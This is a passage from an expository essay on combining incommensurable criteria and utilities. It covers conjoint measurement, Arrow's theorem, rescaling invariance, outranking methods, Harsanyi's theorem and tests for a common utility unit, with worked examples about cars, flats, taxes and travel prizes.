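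Each of these theorems proves that preferences with a certain structure determine a common unit, but gives no reason to think that any actual person's preferences have that structure. For some choices, they clearly do not. Bouyssou and Pirlot observe that most gourmets prefer red wine with beef and white wine with fish, which violates preferential independence between the main course and the wine. Someone who likes variety may prefer pizza today if tomorrow's meal is steak, and steak today if tomorrow's is pizza.

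Many decision analysts reply that such cases almost always come from a poor choice of criteria. If variety matters, they say, it should be a separate criterion. That is good advice for building a model, but it weakens the theorem as a claim about people, because an analyst who can redefine the criteria after every failure will rarely have to conclude that no common unit exists.

Some of the conditions are easier to test by observation than others. Two choices can refute preferential independence, and three judgements of exact equality can refute the Thomsen condition. Wakker lists several experimental tests of conditions like these, going back to 1959. He regards the Archimedean condition as purely technical because no observation could verify or falsify it. But he warns that harmless-looking conditions can have empirical content in combination, even when the data refute none of them separately.

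An example from Bouyssou and Pirlot can illustrate the warning. Recast it as nine jobs that combine a high, middle or low salary with a long, medium or short holiday. Someone ranks them all, with no ties, and the ranking satisfies ordering and preferential independence. Among other things, this person prefers

- high salary and short holiday to middle salary and medium holiday,
- middle salary and medium holiday to low salary and long holiday,
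- low salary and medium holiday to middle salary and short holiday,
- middle salary and long holiday to high salary and medium holiday.

If the values added up, the first two preferences would make a high salary with a short holiday worth more than a low salary with a long one. Adding the last two and cancelling common terms gives the opposite. So no sum fits these preferences, although the Thomsen condition is trivially satisfied because there are no exact matches. Imagining intermediate salaries and holidays to make solvability true would not help, because any sum that fitted the larger set would also fit the original nine jobs. For a finite list of options, the exact requirement for an additive representation is an infinite series of cancellation conditions, and no finite part of the series is enough for lists of every size. For any particular list, though, a computer can check by linear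 programming whether suitable values exist.

Standard sequences are also hard to carry out reliably. They depend on judgements of exact equality, which are less reliable than simple preferences, and on imaginary options, which are harder to judge than real ones. Each answer is also the starting point for the next, so if the job-seeker had mistakenly said £33,500 instead of £33,000 in the first round, the error would have carried into every later salary in the table. Bouyssou and Pirlot report that practising analysts seldom seem to use the method. Most use simpler procedures with less theoretical support, such as asking people directly for ratings or half-way points.

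## Theorems on combining scores that share no unit

The job-seekers supplied a unit by answering questions about trade-offs and gambles. Often an analyst has no such answers, only a table of every option's score on every criterion, and must combine the scores by some general rule. Economists have studied almost the same problem since the 1950s, with voters in place of criteria. Their theorems show which rules can still be used as the scores become less comparable.

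### Arrow's theorem with criteria in place of voters

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked how a society could turn its members' rankings of some options into one overall ranking. A list of criteria poses the same problem, because each criterion also yields a ranking, for example from the most comfortable car to the least. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, carries Arrow's four conditions over to criteria:

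- Unrestricted domain: the rule produces an overall ranking whatever the rankings on the separate criteria are.
- Weak Pareto: an option that is better on every criterion ranks higher overall.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of two options depends only on how those two rank on each criterion.
- Non-dictatorship: no criterion is a dictator, meaning one where the option that is better on it always ranks higher overall.

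Arrow proved that if there are at least three options, no rule satisfies all four.

Majority voting across criteria can fail to produce an overall ranking. Suppose someone scores three flats for location, size and quiet. Flat A gets (3, 2, 1), flat B gets (2, 1, 3) and flat C gets (1, 3, 2). A is better than B on location and size, B is better than C on location and quiet, and C is better than A on size and quiet. If winning on two of the three criteria makes a flat better overall, these comparisons form a preference cycle, so the flats can't be ranked.

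Klimenko uses Arrow's theorem to argue that such cycles are unavoidable. He gives an option +1 for each criterion on which it wins and −1 for each on which it loses, then adds these using almost equal weights, chosen to prevent ties. With three or more criteria, this rule satisfies weak Pareto, independence and non-dictatorship. (With two, the slightly heavier criterion would settle every disagreement and so be a dictator.) Since Arrow showed that no rule can satisfy these conditions and always produce a ranking, the rule must produce a cycle for some tables of scores.

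Non-dictatorship is less compelling for criteria than for voters. A car buyer who uses comfort only to break ties in safety makes safety a dictator in Arrow's sense. This rule is coherent and satisfies the other three conditions. But most buyers would give up a little safety for a lot of comfort, so they need a rule that uses more information than rankings.

### Which rules survive which rescalings

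Arrow's rules take only rankings as input. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proposed that they take numbers instead, along with a statement of which rescalings of the numbers preserve their information. The overall ranking must stay the same under all of those rescalings. Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, credit this method to Sen, to d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) and to Roberts (1980), among others.

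The table lists the main cases, each of which keeps Arrow's other conditions wherever possible. Here x is a score on criterion k, and the multipliers a and aₖ are positive. A subscript means the number can differ between criteria.

| What the scores support | Permitted rescalings | Rules that survive | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only an order on each criterion | Any increasing function, chosen separately for each criterion | Dictatorship by one criterion | Arrow's theorem |
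| Separate interval scales | aₖx + bₖ | Dictatorship by one criterion | Two scores on such a scale carry only an order |
| Unit comparability | ax + bₖ | Weighted sums | The shifts cancel when two options are compared |
| Level comparability | One increasing function for all criteria | Judging by the lowest score, among others | The lowest score stays the lowest |
| Comparable units and levels | ax + b | Sums, lowest-score rules and mixtures of them | Both kinds of comparison stay the same |
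| Separate ratio scales, positive scores | aₖx | Weighted products | Every option's product changes by the same factor |

The result for separate interval scales may be surprising, because these scales contain more information than rankings. If three cars score 2, 5 and 6 for comfort, the first gap is three times the second whatever the unit. But under independence, the analyst can't use the third car when comparing the first two. Moving the zero and changing the unit can turn 2 and 5 into 0 and 1, or 0 and 1,000, so the two scores show only that the second car is more comfortable, and Arrow's theorem applies again. Knowing how large the gaps are on each criterion doesn't help without a way to compare gaps on different criteria.

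If both units and levels are comparable, many compromises become possible. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, describe a family of rules that sort the scores from highest to lowest and give the i-th score a weight of i^δ − (i − 1)^δ. If δ is 1, this is the ordinary sum, and car A, with scores of (2, 9), beats car B, with (5, 4). If δ is 2, the higher score gets weight 1 and the lower score weight 3, so B wins by 17 to 15. As δ grows, the rule approaches judging by the lowest score alone. The Choquet integral with equal values of ν₁ and ν₂ gives the same kind of mixture.

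Morreau and Weymark object that this approach cannot distinguish a real change in well-being from a change of units. In their example, two people have well-being of (40, 70) under policy x and (50, 50) under policy y. A planner prefers the higher total unless someone falls below a certain level of well-being, in which case the worst-off person takes priority. The planner therefore chooses x. If everyone's well-being really halves, to (20, 35) and (25, 25), someone is now below that level and the planner switches to y. Halving the unit of measurement would then return the recorded numbers to (40, 70) and (50, 50). Nobody would be better off, so the planner should still choose y, but a rule that takes only the numbers as input has to choose x because the numbers are the same as at the start.

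Their solution is to make the units part of the input. An analyst who knows the units of criterion scores can likewise adjust the weights when the units change. The result for separate interval scales therefore rules out finding the weights from the scores alone, but not weighted sums in general. To use a weighted sum, an analyst needs further information, such as the trade-offs a person would accept.

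### Products need a zero instead of a common unit

Multiplying the scores needs no common unit. Car A's product is 2 × 9 = 18 and car B's is 5 × 4 = 20, so B ranks first. Recording comfort in units ten times smaller changes the products to 180 and 200, and B still ranks first. The ranking stays the same for any change of unit on either criterion.

But adding 10 to both comfort scores makes the products 12 × 9 = 108 and 15 × 4 = 60, so A now ranks first. A product is meaningful only if each scale has a real zero. Cost and travel time have one, but a comfort rating from a survey probably doesn't.

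The zero matters because a product compares proportional changes. Going from car A to car B multiplies comfort by 2.5 and divides safety by 2.25, so the proportional gain is larger than the loss. A buyer who cares more about safety can square the safety score, which makes the products 2 × 81 = 162 and 5 × 16 = 80 and puts A first. Exponents act as weights, so squaring safety means that a 1 per cent gain in safety makes up for a loss of about 2 per cent in comfort. The plain product also has an exchange rate, 1 per cent for 1 per cent, but this is easy to miss because the formula shows no weights. This matters in practice because some development indices multiply their components.

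The scores must not be negative either. The product of −2 and −9 is 18 and the product of −1 and −1 is 1, although the second pair is better on both criteria. Okasha reports that having a separate ratio scale for each criterion is not, in general, enough to avoid Arrow's result, but that Tsui and Weymark (1997) showed it is enough if all scores are non-negative.

If the scales have no natural zero, an analyst can choose a reference point. Shilov, He and colleagues (2025) do this for road traffic in *Invariant Price of Anarchy*. Engineers often measure the harm from selfish driving by dividing the total travel time in the worst stable traffic pattern by the lowest possible total. With totals of 20 and 10 minutes, the ratio is 2. If the engineers also count a stretch of road that takes drivers a combined 100 minutes whichever routes they choose, the ratio falls to 120/110, or about 1.1, although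 no driver has changed route.

Shilov and colleagues instead measure how far each traveller's cost lies below the cost at which that traveller would give up the trip. A weighted product of these savings gives the same ranking whatever unit and zero are used for each traveller's cost. If the costs share a unit, a family of rules can be used, ranging from the sum of the savings to the smallest saving alone.

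The choice of reference point can now change which car wins. Measured from a car that scores (0, 0), B still beats A by 20 to 18. Measured from a car that scores (1, 3), A's gains are 1 and 6 and B's are 4 and 1, so A wins by 6 to 4. Adding 10 to every comfort score no longer matters, because the reference car's score rises too. The buyer doesn't have to compare units, but does have to choose the reference car.

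### Equal treatment applies to people but not to criteria

Many theorems about combining people's utilities include a condition called anonymity, which requires an outcome to stay equally good if two people swap their levels of well-being. A policy that gives Ann 2 and Ben 9 is as good as one that gives Ann 9 and Ben 2, because it shouldn't matter who gets which level. Anonymity also rules out a dictator, meaning one person whose preferences always decide the ranking.

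Impartiality gives no reason to treat criteria alike. A car that scores 2 for comfort and 9 for safety need not be as good as one that scores 9 for comfort and 2 for safety. Swapping the scores also assumes that a 9 means the same thing on both scales. Even for people, Shilov and colleagues treat anonymity as optional, since a traffic planner may have reasons to give some travellers priority.

A theorem in Blackorby and colleagues shows what difference this makes. It concerns three or more people and uses four conditions:

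- The ranking is continuous, so small changes in well-being don't cause sudden jumps.
- A change that benefits somebody and harms nobody is an improvement.
- Anonymity holds.
- People whom a choice does not affect have no influence on it, whatever their level of well-being.

These conditions hold exactly when the ranking is given by a sum Σ g(uᵢ), where uᵢ is person i's utility and g is the same increasing function for everyone. The proof first derives a sum with a separate function for each person, Σ gᵢ(uᵢ), and then uses anonymity to show that these functions are all the same.

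When criteria replace people, the last condition becomes preferential independence, and the proof has to stop before its final step. The result is a sum with a separate curve for each criterion, the additive form that conjoint measurement also produces. The curves include the weights, and no principle of fairness makes those weights equal. A moral principle can help determine the weights for people, but a car buyer's own trade-offs have to determine them for criteria.

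### Differences, signs and thresholds

The pairwise comparisons that Klimenko wants to put in place of utilities are unnecessary if they are just differences between scores. A weighted sum of such differences is one total minus another:

Σ wₖ[rₖ(A) − rₖ(B)] = Σ wₖrₖ(A) − Σ wₖrₖ(B).

No cycle can then occur, and Klimenko accepts in a later example about risk and benefit that a linear comparison like this implies an absolute utility. A cycle can arise only if the differences are altered before they are added.

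One way to combine the scores is to keep only the signs of their differences, as majority voting does. Another is to ignore differences below a threshold. The table compares both methods with the plain sum for the three flats, using a threshold of 1.5.

| Flats compared | Differences in location, size and quiet | Sum of differences | More criteria won | Sum after ignoring small differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
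| A minus B | +1, +1, −2 | 0, a tie | A, 2 to 1 | −2, so B is preferred |
| B minus C | +1, −2, +1 | 0, a tie | B, 2 to 1 | −2, so C is preferred |
| C minus A | −2, +1, +1 | 0, a tie | C, 2 to 1 | −2, so A is preferred |

Both methods give a cycle, but in opposite directions, because counting signs ranks the flat with two small advantages higher and the threshold ranks the flat with one large advantage higher. The threshold cycle doesn't depend on the totals being tied. Adding 0.2 to each of A's scores and subtracting 0.2 from each of C's makes the totals 6.6, 6 and 5.4, but the flat-hunter would still prefer B to A, C to B and A to C.

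Klimenko attributes the general result to the economist Yew-Kwang Ng. With a single criterion, a threshold only makes indifference intransitive. If three flats score 0, 1 and 2, neighbouring scores seem equal, but 2 is noticeably better than 0. Full cycles are possible with three or more criteria, and also with two if the thresholds, multiplied by the weights, are unequal.

The case of two criteria may explain how a series of improvements can end badly. Klimenko describes makers of industrial turbines who keep cutting technical margins to gain efficiency. Suppose each new design gains 0.5 on efficiency and loses 1 on robustness, in a common unit. Suppose also that buyers notice every difference in efficiency but no difference in robustness below 1.5. They prefer each design to the one before. But the third design is 1 better than the first on efficiency and 2 worse on robustness, so they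 prefer the first to the third.

He also simulated a competition in which losing options copied the winners, with random changes. When comparisons of risk were exact, the population settled into an equilibrium. When small differences in risk counted for less, risk and benefit rose together until the high-benefit state collapsed, and the cycle repeated. The simulation shows that giving small differences less weight can produce such cycles, but it is not evidence that this causes actual market crashes.

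In all these threshold cases, the underlying scores share a unit. A person who chooses in cycles may have commensurable criteria and just be overlooking small differences. They can avoid full cycles by ignoring small differences in the totals instead of on each criterion.

Klimenko gives a harder case, in which the strengths of preference are not differences between scores. It adapts a subscription offer for *The Economist* that Dan Ariely made famous, in which readers can choose the web edition, the print edition or both. Klimenko grades "better" as 1 and "clearly better" as 2. He finds print better than web, and the bundle of both clearly better than either one alone. No values for the three products fit these grades, because if the bundle beats print by 2 and print beats web by 1, the bundle must beat web by 3, not 2.

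Prices of $60 for web, $80 for print and $130 for both get price scores of 3, 7/3 and 2/3. Web is then better than both editions together by 7/3 − 2 = 1/3, both together are better than print by 2 − 5/3 = 1/3, and print is better than web by 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. (He prints the cycle in the opposite direction, apparently through a slip of sign.)

The example would be more convincing with finer grades. Values of 0 for web, 0.8 for print and 2.4 for both have gaps of 0.8, 1.6 and 2.4, which round to the grades he gives. So his grades could come from an ordinary scale of value, rounded too coarsely.

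To choose from a cycle, Klimenko averages each option's advantage over every option on the list. This always gives a ranking, but it violates independence. When a web subscription costs $60 and the print-only and combined subscriptions cost $120 each, web and combined tie if they are the only options. Adding print-only puts combined ahead, because combined beats print-only by more than web does. Ariely's readers behaved similarly: 32 per cent chose combined when the only alternative was web, but 84 per cent did when print-only was also offered. The averages may describe such choices well, but they are not absolute utilities, because they depend on which options are present.

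### Outranking methods and weights as votes

Bernard Roy, a French specialist in decision analysis, developed ELECTRE, a family of methods based on comparing options in pairs. In *Evaluation and Decision Models*, Bouyssou, Marchant and colleagues apply the simplest version to a real decision from 1993, when a Belgian engineering student called Thierry compared 14 four-year-old cars on cost, acceleration, pick-up in a high gear, brakes and road-holding.

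For each ordered pair of cars, the method adds up the weights of the criteria on which the first car is at least as good as the second. The first car outranks the second if this sum exceeds a threshold, usually set above half the total weight, unless there is a veto. A veto applies if the second car is so much better on one criterion that no advantages elsewhere could justify preferring the first.

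Bouyssou and colleagues give the five criteria weights of 10, 8, 6, 6 and 6. A Peugeot 309 GTI 16V beats a Nissan Sunny on acceleration, pick-up and road-holding, which together have 20 of the total weight of 36. The Nissan is better on price and brakes, which have the other 16. With a threshold of half the total weight, the Peugeot outranks the Nissan if there is no veto.

These weights work like votes. The Peugeot wins on pick-up because it covers a kilometre in 34.8 seconds instead of 34.9, and this tenth of a second earns it all 6 points. If the Nissan had taken 34.7 seconds, it would have won by 22 points to 14. In a weighted sum, such a small difference would hardly affect the result. But Thierry could record the times in minutes or the costs in another currency without changing the votes, so the method needs no common unit.

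Weights from a weighted sum are therefore unsuitable as votes. Thierry proposed weights of 1, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 for scores that he had divided by the highest value on each criterion. As votes, these weights would give acceleration and pick-up 60 per cent of the total, so a car that won on both could never lose to a safer one. If he had instead scaled the scores from 0 for the lowest value to 1 for the highest, equivalent weights, which rank the cars identically in a weighted sum, would have given those two criteria only 27 per cent.

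Because outranking compares options two at a time, it often fails to produce a ranking. When Bouyssou and colleagues counted a car as preferred if it was at least as good on three of the five criteria, they found cycles among Thierry's cars. Requiring four criteria removed the cycles, but then neither the Peugeot nor the Nissan was preferred to the other. ELECTRE treats the cars in a cycle as equivalent and then finds a kernel, a set of cars that do not outrank each other, chosen so that every car outside the set is outranked by at least one car in it. The kernel is a shortlist and may include poor options, since a car that cannot be compared with any other always belongs to it.

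Supporters of the method think that a complete ranking often claims more than anyone's preferences justify. A ranking may also be unnecessary. Roy (1976), in *A Conceptual Framework for a Normative Theory of "Decision-Aid"*, points out that someone handling credit applications may want to accept the good ones, reject the very bad ones and examine the rest more closely. This is a reasonable defence when the task is sorting, but Thierry wanted to choose one car. The veto also brings back part of the problem that outranking was meant to avoid. To set it, Thierry has to judge how large a difference in braking would outweigh every possible advantage on the other criteria, which is still a comparison between criteria, though much rougher than an exchange rate.

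### Choosing between scientific theories

Philosophers of science have argued about whether Arrow's theorem threatens the rational choice between rival theories. Thomas Kuhn held that scientists judge theories by accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, and that there is no single correct way to weigh these. Two scientists could therefore choose different theories without either being irrational. Okasha noticed that Arrow's theorem seems to imply that there is no acceptable rule at all for choosing among three or more theories, if each criterion provides only a ranking and Arrow's conditions are reasonable for theories.

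He thinks scientists can sometimes escape because their scores contain more information than rankings do. A statistician may measure a model's simplicity by counting its adjustable parameters, and its fit by summing the squared errors of its predictions. Bayesians, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities, multiply a theory's probability before the evidence by the probability of the evidence if the theory is true. Suppose these are 0.6 and 0.1 for one theory and 0.2 and 0.4 for another. The products are 0.06 and 0.08, so the second theory ranks higher even though it was less plausible at the start. This is the product rule again, applied to two scales that each have a true zero.

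Okasha admits that once the scores contain enough information to avoid Arrow's result, many rules satisfy the conditions, and Kuhn's problem of choosing between them returns. Bayesians have separate arguments for multiplying, but nobody has comparable arguments for combining fruitfulness with scope.

Stegenga, in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, doubts that scientists can often compare criteria in the way this escape requires, and adds that the criteria would have to share a scale. Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, largely shares Stegenga's doubt but rejects the claim that the criteria must share a scale, because scores can be multiplied even when each criterion has its own ratio scale.

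*Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposes instead that if a verdict such as "good" means the same for simplicity as for accuracy, scientists can compare levels across criteria, and Arrow's result no longer applies. The difficulty is justifying that assumption, as it was with the stars in hotel reviews.

The most damaging reply to the original argument comes from Michael Morreau, who had already examined the analogy with voting in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*. He rejects the condition of unrestricted domain. A voter could have had different preferences, and different data could have made another theory the most accurate. But the order of two theories by simplicity could not have been different, because a theory with different equations would be a different theory. So it is unreasonable to demand a rule that can handle every possible ranking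 by simplicity.

Okasha concedes this, with some doubts about what makes a theory the same theory. He denies that it removes the threat, because economists have proved results like Arrow's for many smaller domains. As far as he knew, it was an open question whether such a result holds when simplicity is fixed and accuracy can vary, though John Weymark had given him a partial answer. With two criteria and no ties on either, some rules satisfy Arrow's other conditions, but among any three theories there is at least one pair for which a single criterion always decides.

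Such a rule is easy to construct. One example puts the simplest theory first whatever the data show, and ranks the others by accuracy. It always gives a ranking, it never puts a theory below one that is worse on both criteria, and neither criterion is a dictator over all pairs, but no scientist would accept it. Morreau is right that Arrow's original theorem does not apply here, but a rule that avoids the theorem may still be a poor way to choose between theories.

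His objection also applies to ordinary decisions. A buyer with a fixed list of cars and known scores needs only one ranking, whereas Arrow's theorem concerns rules that must work for every possible table of scores. The theorem is a more serious problem for a government manual or a piece of software, because the people who write it cannot know what scores users will enter.

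## Theorems on a shared unit for different people

The argument that nobody can compare Ann's satisfaction with Ben's is older than Robbins, who made it famous among economists in the 1930s. Levy and Peart (2016) quote the Victorian economist W. S. Jevons, who argued that if everything affected one person a thousand times more strongly than it affected another, nobody could discover the difference. Multiplying all of Ann's utilities by 1,000 changes none of her preferences, even between gambles.

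In 1957 Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa used an example with rulers to explain why it is hard to find a shared unit for two people's utilities. Two people whose rulers have different markings can work out how the markings relate by measuring the same table. For utilities, Luce and Raiffa wrote, there seems to be no "outside thing" that both people could measure. Caradonna and Raines (2026) quote this remark in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* and try to supply such an object.

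Robbins still allowed policy to take account of the sizes of people's gains. According to *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, a hostile account, he let economists compare people if they openly assumed that everyone has an "equal capacity for satisfaction" in similar circumstances. He regarded this as an ethical assumption that economics could not establish. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a reprint of a comment from 1938, Robbins (1997) called the practical implications of the dispute very slender. Hammitt (2026) reaches a similar position on cost-benefit analyses that give extra weight to some people's gains. Every method of estimating how much an extra pound adds to different people's well-being relies on strong assumptions, so he thinks analysts must choose the weights by judgement.

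### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 John Harsanyi proved that a planner who accepts three conditions must add up people's utilities:

- Each person ranks gambles by expected utility.
- The planner also ranks gambles by expected utility.
- If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is the planner.

The planner's utility must then have the form W = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. If the planner also prefers any change that benefits somebody and harms nobody, the weights aᵢ can all be positive. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey observe in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) that most applied work on welfare relies on this formula, although they think it can miss important questions of distribution.

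Suppose, for example, that one outcome gives Ann and Ben utilities of (4, 0) and another gives them (0, 4). An even gamble between these outcomes gives each of them an expected utility of 2, so both find it as good as (2, 2) for certain. By the third condition, the planner does too. The planner's utility W for the gamble is also the average of W for the two outcomes, so W(2, 2) = ½W(4, 0) + ½W(0, 4). The same reasoning applies to any outcomes and any probabilities, and only a weighted sum plus a constant satisfies all the resulting equations.

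The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Like the weights on criteria, these weights have no meaning until someone has chosen the scales. But even with fixed scales, every set of positive weights satisfies the three conditions. A planner who counts Ann's gains a thousand times as heavily as Ben's satisfies them, and so does one who counts both equally. Any planner who meets the conditions trades Ann's gains against Ben's at some rate, although none of the conditions includes such a rate. Nebel, in *Extensive measurement in social choice*, reports that Philippe Mongin called this comparability between people a "surprise effect" of the theorem.

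Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection, that Harsanyi's sum need not be a sum of well-being. Suppose Ann and Ben have well-being of 1 and 49 under one policy and 25 and 16 under another. The totals are 50 and 41, so a utilitarian chooses the first. But if Ann and Ben are cautious, the utility that predicts their choices between gambles might be the square root of their well-being. Harsanyi adds these utilities instead. With equal weights, his totals are 1 + 7 = 8 and 5 + 4 = 9, so his planner chooses the second.

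Choices between gambles also don't force anyone to use expected utility as the measure. If expected utility U ranks Ann's gambles correctly, so does e^U, because it rises whenever U rises. A planner who adds people's U values ranks policies the same way as one who multiplies their e^U values, so calling the planner's rule a sum seems to be a convention.

Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, accepts that the additive representation is arbitrary but denies that this is a problem for utilitarians. Utilitarianism is a view about combining amounts of well-being, and adding one set of numbers can describe the same combination as multiplying another. If shopkeepers recorded weights as exponentials, they would multiply the entries for two bags of flour to find the total, and the flour would weigh the same. This is a good answer to the complaint about convention, but it doesn't help Harsanyi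 with the square roots, because he still has to show that people's attitudes to risk reveal how well off they are.

### A change that adds the same amount to every utility

Caradonna and Raines look for the "outside thing" in changes to the world that anyone can describe without mentioning preferences. In their simplest case, there are two goods, and each person's utility equals the quantity of the first good, which economists call a numeraire, plus a function of the second that can differ from person to person. An extra t units of the first good then raises anyone's utility by t, so a utility difference of t has the same interpretation for everyone.

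A virtual commodity extends this idea to changes that need not involve any single good. It is a family of smooth transformations φₜ, where φₜ(x) is the result of adding t units to the social state x. Adding zero units must leave x unchanged, so φ₀(x) = x. Adding t units and then s units must have the same effect as adding s + t units at once, so φₛ(φₜ(x)) = φₛ₊ₜ(x), as long as the changes are feasible. For example, φₜ could multiply every quantity in x by eᵗ, because multiplying by eᵗ and then by eˢ is the same as multiplying by eˢ⁺ᵗ.

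A virtual commodity is a unit for the utility function u if

u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t

for every state x and every feasible t. Several people's utilities are interpersonally comparable, in the paper's sense, if one virtual commodity is a unit for all of them.

For one person, choosing the unit determines the utility function except for its zero. Suppose Ann wants as much as possible of some good. If each unit of utility corresponds to adding a fixed quantity of the good, her utility is the quantity x. If each unit corresponds to multiplying the quantity by a fixed factor, her utility is ln x. Both functions describe the same preferences, but they have different units. Caradonna and Raines prove that every smooth utility function has a unit of this kind, and that two functions for the same preferences share a unit only if they differ by a constant.

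Their paper also extends a well-known theorem on sums to lists of comparable utilities. A planner who relies only on comparisons of gains and accepts strong Pareto, anonymity and independence of irrelevant alternatives must add the utilities with equal weights. The common unit justifies comparing the gains, but giving everyone's units equal weight depends on anonymity, which is an ethical condition.

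### The test for a common unit

Suppose a town is choosing x, its hectares of parkland, and y, its library hours per day. Ann cares only about parks, so her utility is u₁ = x, and Ben cares only about libraries, so his is u₂ = y. The gradient of a utility function lists how fast it rises with each quantity, so Ann's is (1, 0) and Ben's is (0, 1).

The test uses the affine hull of these gradients, which contains every combination of them whose coefficients, possibly negative, add up to 1. For two different gradients, it is the whole straight line through them. Caradonna and Raines prove that, if the number of independent gradients is the same at every state (the constant-rank assumption), a common unit exists exactly when the affine hull never contains zero.

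One direction of the proof is short. Adding a common unit must raise every utility at a rate of 1, so any combination of those rates whose coefficients add up to 1 must also equal 1. If the same combination of gradients were zero, the combination of rates would be 0, which is a contradiction.

Ann and Ben pass the test because the line through (1, 0) and (0, 1) does not go through (0, 0). One common unit is a hectare of parkland plus an hour of library opening, which together raise each person's utility by 1.

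If instead u₁ = x and u₂ = 2x, the gradients are (1, 0) and (2, 0). Twice the first minus the second is (0, 0), and the coefficients, 2 and −1, add up to 1, so the pair fails. This happens because any change that raises u₁ by t raises u₂ by 2t. These two people have identical preferences, and they would pass if the analyst recorded both utilities as x.

The constant-rank assumption excludes some cases where no smooth common unit exists even though the affine hull of the gradients never contains zero. For example, let x and y now measure changes from the present plan, and take u₁ = x and u₂ = x + x²y + y³/3 near (0, 0). A common unit would have to change y by −2xy/(x² + y²) for each unit of x. This ratio is −1 wherever y = x and +1 wherever y = −x, however close the plan is to the present one, so the unit cannot be smooth. It fails because the two gradients coincide at the present plan but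 differ at every other plan nearby. Such points are exceptional, so Caradonna and Raines reasonably call the assumption mild.

A more serious limitation is that the test excludes little when people want different things. If the analyst records Ben's utility as 1,000y, the gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1,000), and the pair still passes. The common unit is now a hectare of parkland together with a thousandth of an hour of library time. The test therefore cannot settle Jevons's question. When a state describes what each person consumes and each cares only about their own share, the gradients are always independent, so every list of utilities passes.

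The test is more restrictive when preferences overlap. Suppose Cath values both amenities, with u₃ = x + y. The original three utilities fail the test because (1, 0) + (0, 1) − (1, 1) = (0, 0) and the coefficients add up to 1. The analyst can fix this in many ways without changing Cath's scale, and the choice can affect which plan ranks first. Plan P provides 2 hectares and 6 hours, and plan Q provides 4 hectares and 3 hours.

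| Common unit | Ann | Ben | Cath | Total for P | Total for Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ hectare and ½ hour | 2x | 2y | x + y | 24 | 21 |
| ⅓ hectare and ⅔ hour | 3x | 1.5y | x + y | 23 | 23.5 |

Both lists pass, and the three people's preferences are the same in each. Cath's scale has to fit the other two, but the ratio between Ann's and Ben's scales is still not fixed. Caradonna and Raines claim only to show when a planner can consistently treat utilities as if they shared a unit, not to measure what anyone feels. They accept that choosing between several valid units takes further economic or ethical argument.

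### Three theories of fairness as three units

The same freedom explains a long-running disagreement about how to combine people's preferences over gambles. Suppose Ann and Ben have entered a prize draw and will travel together if they win. They might win nothing, a weekend in York or a fortnight in Greece. Both rate winning nothing at 0 and Greece at 1, but Ann rates York at 0.8 and Ben rates it at 0.2. They can choose either York for certain or a 45 per cent chance of Greece.

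| What the common unit does | What the planner maximises | York for certain | 45% chance of Greece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves probability from nothing to Greece | u₁ + u₂ | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Moves probability from nothing to York | 1.25u₁ + 5u₂ | 2.00 | 2.81 |
| Moves probability from York to Greece | 5u₁ + 1.25u₂ | 4.25 | 2.81 |
| Multiplies the chances of York and Greece by the same factor | u₁ × u₂ | 0.16 | 0.20 |

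Each of the first three units is a shift of a fixed amount of probability, and each yields a weighted sum of the kind Harsanyi described. On this account, his weights are indeterminate because many such shifts would benefit everybody and each implies its own weights. For example, Ben hardly cares about York, so his utility needs four times Ann's weight for a shift of probability to York to count as the same gain for both.

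If the unit is a shift of probability from each person's worst outcome to their best, everyone's utility has the same range. Relative utilitarianism adds utilities normalised in this way. The unit in the last row leads to logarithms, and adding logarithms ranks options the same way as multiplying the original numbers. This gives the Nash product, which multiplies people's gains from the worst outcome.

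Caradonna and Raines use these results to answer Sen and Weymark. With only Ann and Ben, stretched versions of their utilities would also pass the test. If a third person's preferences differ from both of theirs, the only comparable representations left are expected utilities, their logarithms and a family of forms in between, all suitably scaled. Expected utilities are therefore less arbitrary than the critics suggested. But the objection about square roots was that expected utility may not measure well-being, and a consistent common unit is not evidence that it does.

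### Two taxes that rank differently

Applied economists often add up amounts of money instead of utilities. They ask how much income each household would need, at fixed reference prices, to be as well off as it is now. These amounts are called money metric utilities, and they look comparable because they are all in the same currency.

Caradonna and Raines construct a counterexample. Three households buy two goods, each priced at 1. The households have incomes of 1, 1 and 2, and spend 20, 50 and 80 per cent of their income, respectively, on the first good. Tax A raises the price of the first good by 10/23, or about 43 per cent. Tax B raises the price of the second by 10/17, or about 59 per cent. To a first approximation, each tax brings in one unit of revenue.

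With reference prices of 2 and 1, tax A reduces the sum of the money metrics by about 1.55 and tax B reduces it by about 1.31, so a planner who adds the money metrics chooses B. But these utilities fail the test, because when each household has one unit of each good, the three gradients multiplied by 6, −9 and 4 sum to zero, and those coefficients sum to 1. The logarithms of the same utilities pass, with a common unit that multiplies a household's whole basket of goods by a fixed factor. In that unit, the loss from tax A is 15/23, or about 0.65, and the loss from tax B is 15/17, or about 0.88, so the planner chooses A.

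The example proves that measuring everyone in pounds, even at the same prices, doesn't guarantee a common unit of utility. It is a weaker argument for tax A, because the household that spends most on the first good is also the richest, and the logarithmic unit counts a 1 per cent loss to that household the same as a 1 per cent loss to a poor one. Many people would find this equal weighting fair, but the reason to accept it is their sense of fairness rather than the test.

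### Just noticeable differences

In 1881, Francis Edgeworth proposed using the smallest increase in pleasure a person can perceive as a unit that counts equally for everyone. In *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) derive a version of his proposal from ordinary choices.

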